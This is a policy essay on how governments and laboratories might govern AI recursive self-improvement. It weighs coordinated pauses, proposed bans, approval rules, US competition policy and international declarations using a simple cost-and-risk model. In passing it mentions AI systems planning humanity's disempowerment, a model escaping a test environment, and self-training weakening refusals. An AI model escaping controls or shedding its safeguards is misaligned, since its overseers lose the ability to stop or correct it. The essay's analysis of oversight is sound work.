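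According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's condition for a pause is that several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, stop on the same terms. They would also need rules on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who oversees it. This position is appealing because it removes q. If the rival stops too, the measure in the earlier example is worth 5 again instead of 0.5.

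The mechanisms needed for a coordinated, verifiable pause do not exist. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* lists what is missing: a way for laboratories to confirm that their rivals have stopped, agreed thresholds for what counts as too fast, and a body with the standing to call a pause. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

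Critics also doubt Anthropic's sincerity. Outlook Business quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, who accused the company of warning about a danger while racing towards it. The AI researcher Gary Marcus argued that Anthropic was discussing an option it did not plan to take. Scientific American notes that the call came days after the company confidentially filed for its stock market listing. Anthropic does give up nothing by setting a condition that nobody can currently meet. But its motives don't affect whether a joint pause would work, and a better test of its sincerity is how much it spends on making one possible.

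In July, employees of rival AI laboratories jointly called on the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, though they did not ask any company to slow down yet, according to Fortune (2026). Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, among the signatories.

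The more a measure costs, the more reliable the verification has to be. Suppose a rival promises to slow down and keeps its promise with probability k, so that q falls from 0.45 to 0.45 × (1 − k). The example measure, which costs 1, passes once k exceeds about 11%. If it cost 4, k would have to exceed about 78%. Developers could therefore agree on low-cost measures by relying on little more than each other's promises, but a long pause would need inspection that is hard to cheat.

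### Limiting or banning self-improvement

Others want governments to act before all frontier developers agree. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) sets out the position of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The institute wants countries to press companies to limit RSI immediately, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe, and meanwhile to invest in hardware that can verify compliance with a future agreement between the United States and China. Brakel also opposes any law that would shield AI companies from liability. Such a law would leave them bearing even less of L.

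The civil-society *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026) makes a similar demand in more detail. The French safety centre CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect organised it during the UN General Assembly, and it is dated 24 September 2026. It argues that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond and that self-improvement would widen the gap. It calls on governments to turn the companies' own thresholds into a common one that independent bodies verify. A public authority would require developers to demonstrate safety even for models they use only internally, and auditors would be free to choose what to test and to publish their findings.

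This proposal would close several gaps in outside evaluation, including the developer's control over what evaluators examine. Its weak point is that any "limit" has to separate permitted automation from RSI, and the short statement leaves that distinction to future negotiations.

The most severe proposal is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also ban systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Advanced AI development would stop until a new federal agency had clear rules and a review process in place. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

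Penalties like these would deter developers where ordinary liability cannot, because no company could pay for a catastrophe after it had happened. If L is as large as Sanders and Casar fear, a ban is also the least harmful mistake, since a government can lift it later. However, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI systems already in use have the traits the bill would ban. A definition that depends on what a system could easily become is hard for a developer to apply in advance.

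A ban in one country also leaves q unchanged. To address this, Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. These measures would reduce q only to the extent that they worked, and the domestic pause would begin before anyone knew whether they did.

### Governing the loop without stopping it

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's December proposal would require prior approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, which would keep both C and q low. A country could adopt such rules without first persuading its rivals.

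Someone who favours a moratorium can reply that the remaining risk is still too high. Suppose governance leaves a 1% chance of disaster. With L at 1,000, the expected loss is 10, so a moratorium that everyone kept and that removed the risk would be worth any extra cost below 10. If half the developers ignored it, the careful ones would stop while the others continued, which could leave more risk than the governed loop.

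### Putting competition first

The US administration gives q the most weight. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, while promising to watch the technology closely and lead safely and responsibly. In November he told foreign leaders that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

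The reasoning is sound if a rival would be much less careful or would use its lead to do harm, and if American restraint would not make that rival slow down. Under strict rules at home, the United States would then lose its lead and gain little safety. The 2013 model offers some support, since a team far enough ahead can be careful and still stay ahead.

But the leader in that model is safer only if it uses its lead to work on safety, and a government that opposes robust regulation leaves that choice to competing companies. Beijing can apply the same reasoning to Washington. If both do, they end up in the cell of Conitzer's table where both start, and that outcome is worse for each of them if they assign a large negative value to the rival's success. Fear of a rival is therefore a reason to refuse a one-sided slowdown, but not an agreement that both sides can check.

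### Doubting that the loop will close

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions the assumption behind all these positions that RSI could happen fairly soon. Salvaggio argues that recent gains in coding and mathematics come largely from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and that these gains may not extend to the judgement that research requires. Salvaggio also expects a closed loop to converge on the same few ideas, and many agents running on one model do not provide enough variety to prevent this.

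Salvaggio cites a summer 2026 experiment that gave agents the research questions behind unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The human researchers then graded the agents' work. The agents handled the engineering but persisted with approaches that were clearly failing. Chen and colleagues' survey describes similar doubts, including that self-training without an outside signal tends to degrade a model, that computing shortages may prevent runaway growth, and that current systems lack the taste to choose good problems.

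Anthropic replies that AI research rarely depends on great insights. Most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. Even if Claude never develops good research taste, each researcher can direct far more work than before. Chen and colleagues agree that the sceptical results don't limit what bounded self-improvement can achieve when people set the direction. OpenAI's agents also became much better at longer tasks between March and October 2026, so a test from the summer may understate what agents can do now.

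Doubt about whether the loop will close does affect the calculation. If the chance of closing is one in ten, Δp should be divided by ten for any measure that helps only in a closed loop. A cut of 0.5 points becomes 0.05, and with C at 1 and L at 1,000 the measure is no longer worthwhile, even without a rival. Measures that also help in a partly closed loop keep much more of their value. Self-training, for example, weakened refusals even in experiments that people controlled. If people remain essential to research, asking them to approve a promotion will also take relatively little time.

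### What governments have agreed

On 21 September 2026, the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, signed by leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access, and they ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such an institution would supply much of what Anthropic's condition requires, but the signatories have promised only to support the idea.

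*AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asked for safeguards at the UN Security Council that week, and that Britain backed global standards but the United States opposed new international governance structures.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in November, goes further. Nine states, including Britain, France and Japan, signed it along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model "including during training and internal use", so the commitment covers the training loop itself. But these mechanisms are emergency stops, and a company could have them while still letting a script promote every model. The commitment on independent evaluators applies only "where appropriate". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI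 firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, points out that the text contains no shared risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power.

Britain will preside over the G20 in 2027 and wants to take the matter to the group, which includes the United States and China. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" in a speech that the UK Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 cannot make law, so the compact would bind its members only politically unless they wrote it into their own laws.

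The US and China, the two countries that matter most for q, have also talked directly. In September they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China, in its account of the meeting, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) adds that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that agreement in a written statement.

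| Initiative | Who has joined | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at publication | Nothing |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies | Voluntary commitments, with no penalty for breaking them |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Nothing until states agree on a text |
| US–China talks | The United States and China | A dialogue and an incident channel, with no published text on guardrails |

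The incident channel could be useful without further agreement, because either government could use it to warn the other that a model had escaped a test environment. It would not let either government check whether the other's developers had stopped a training run.
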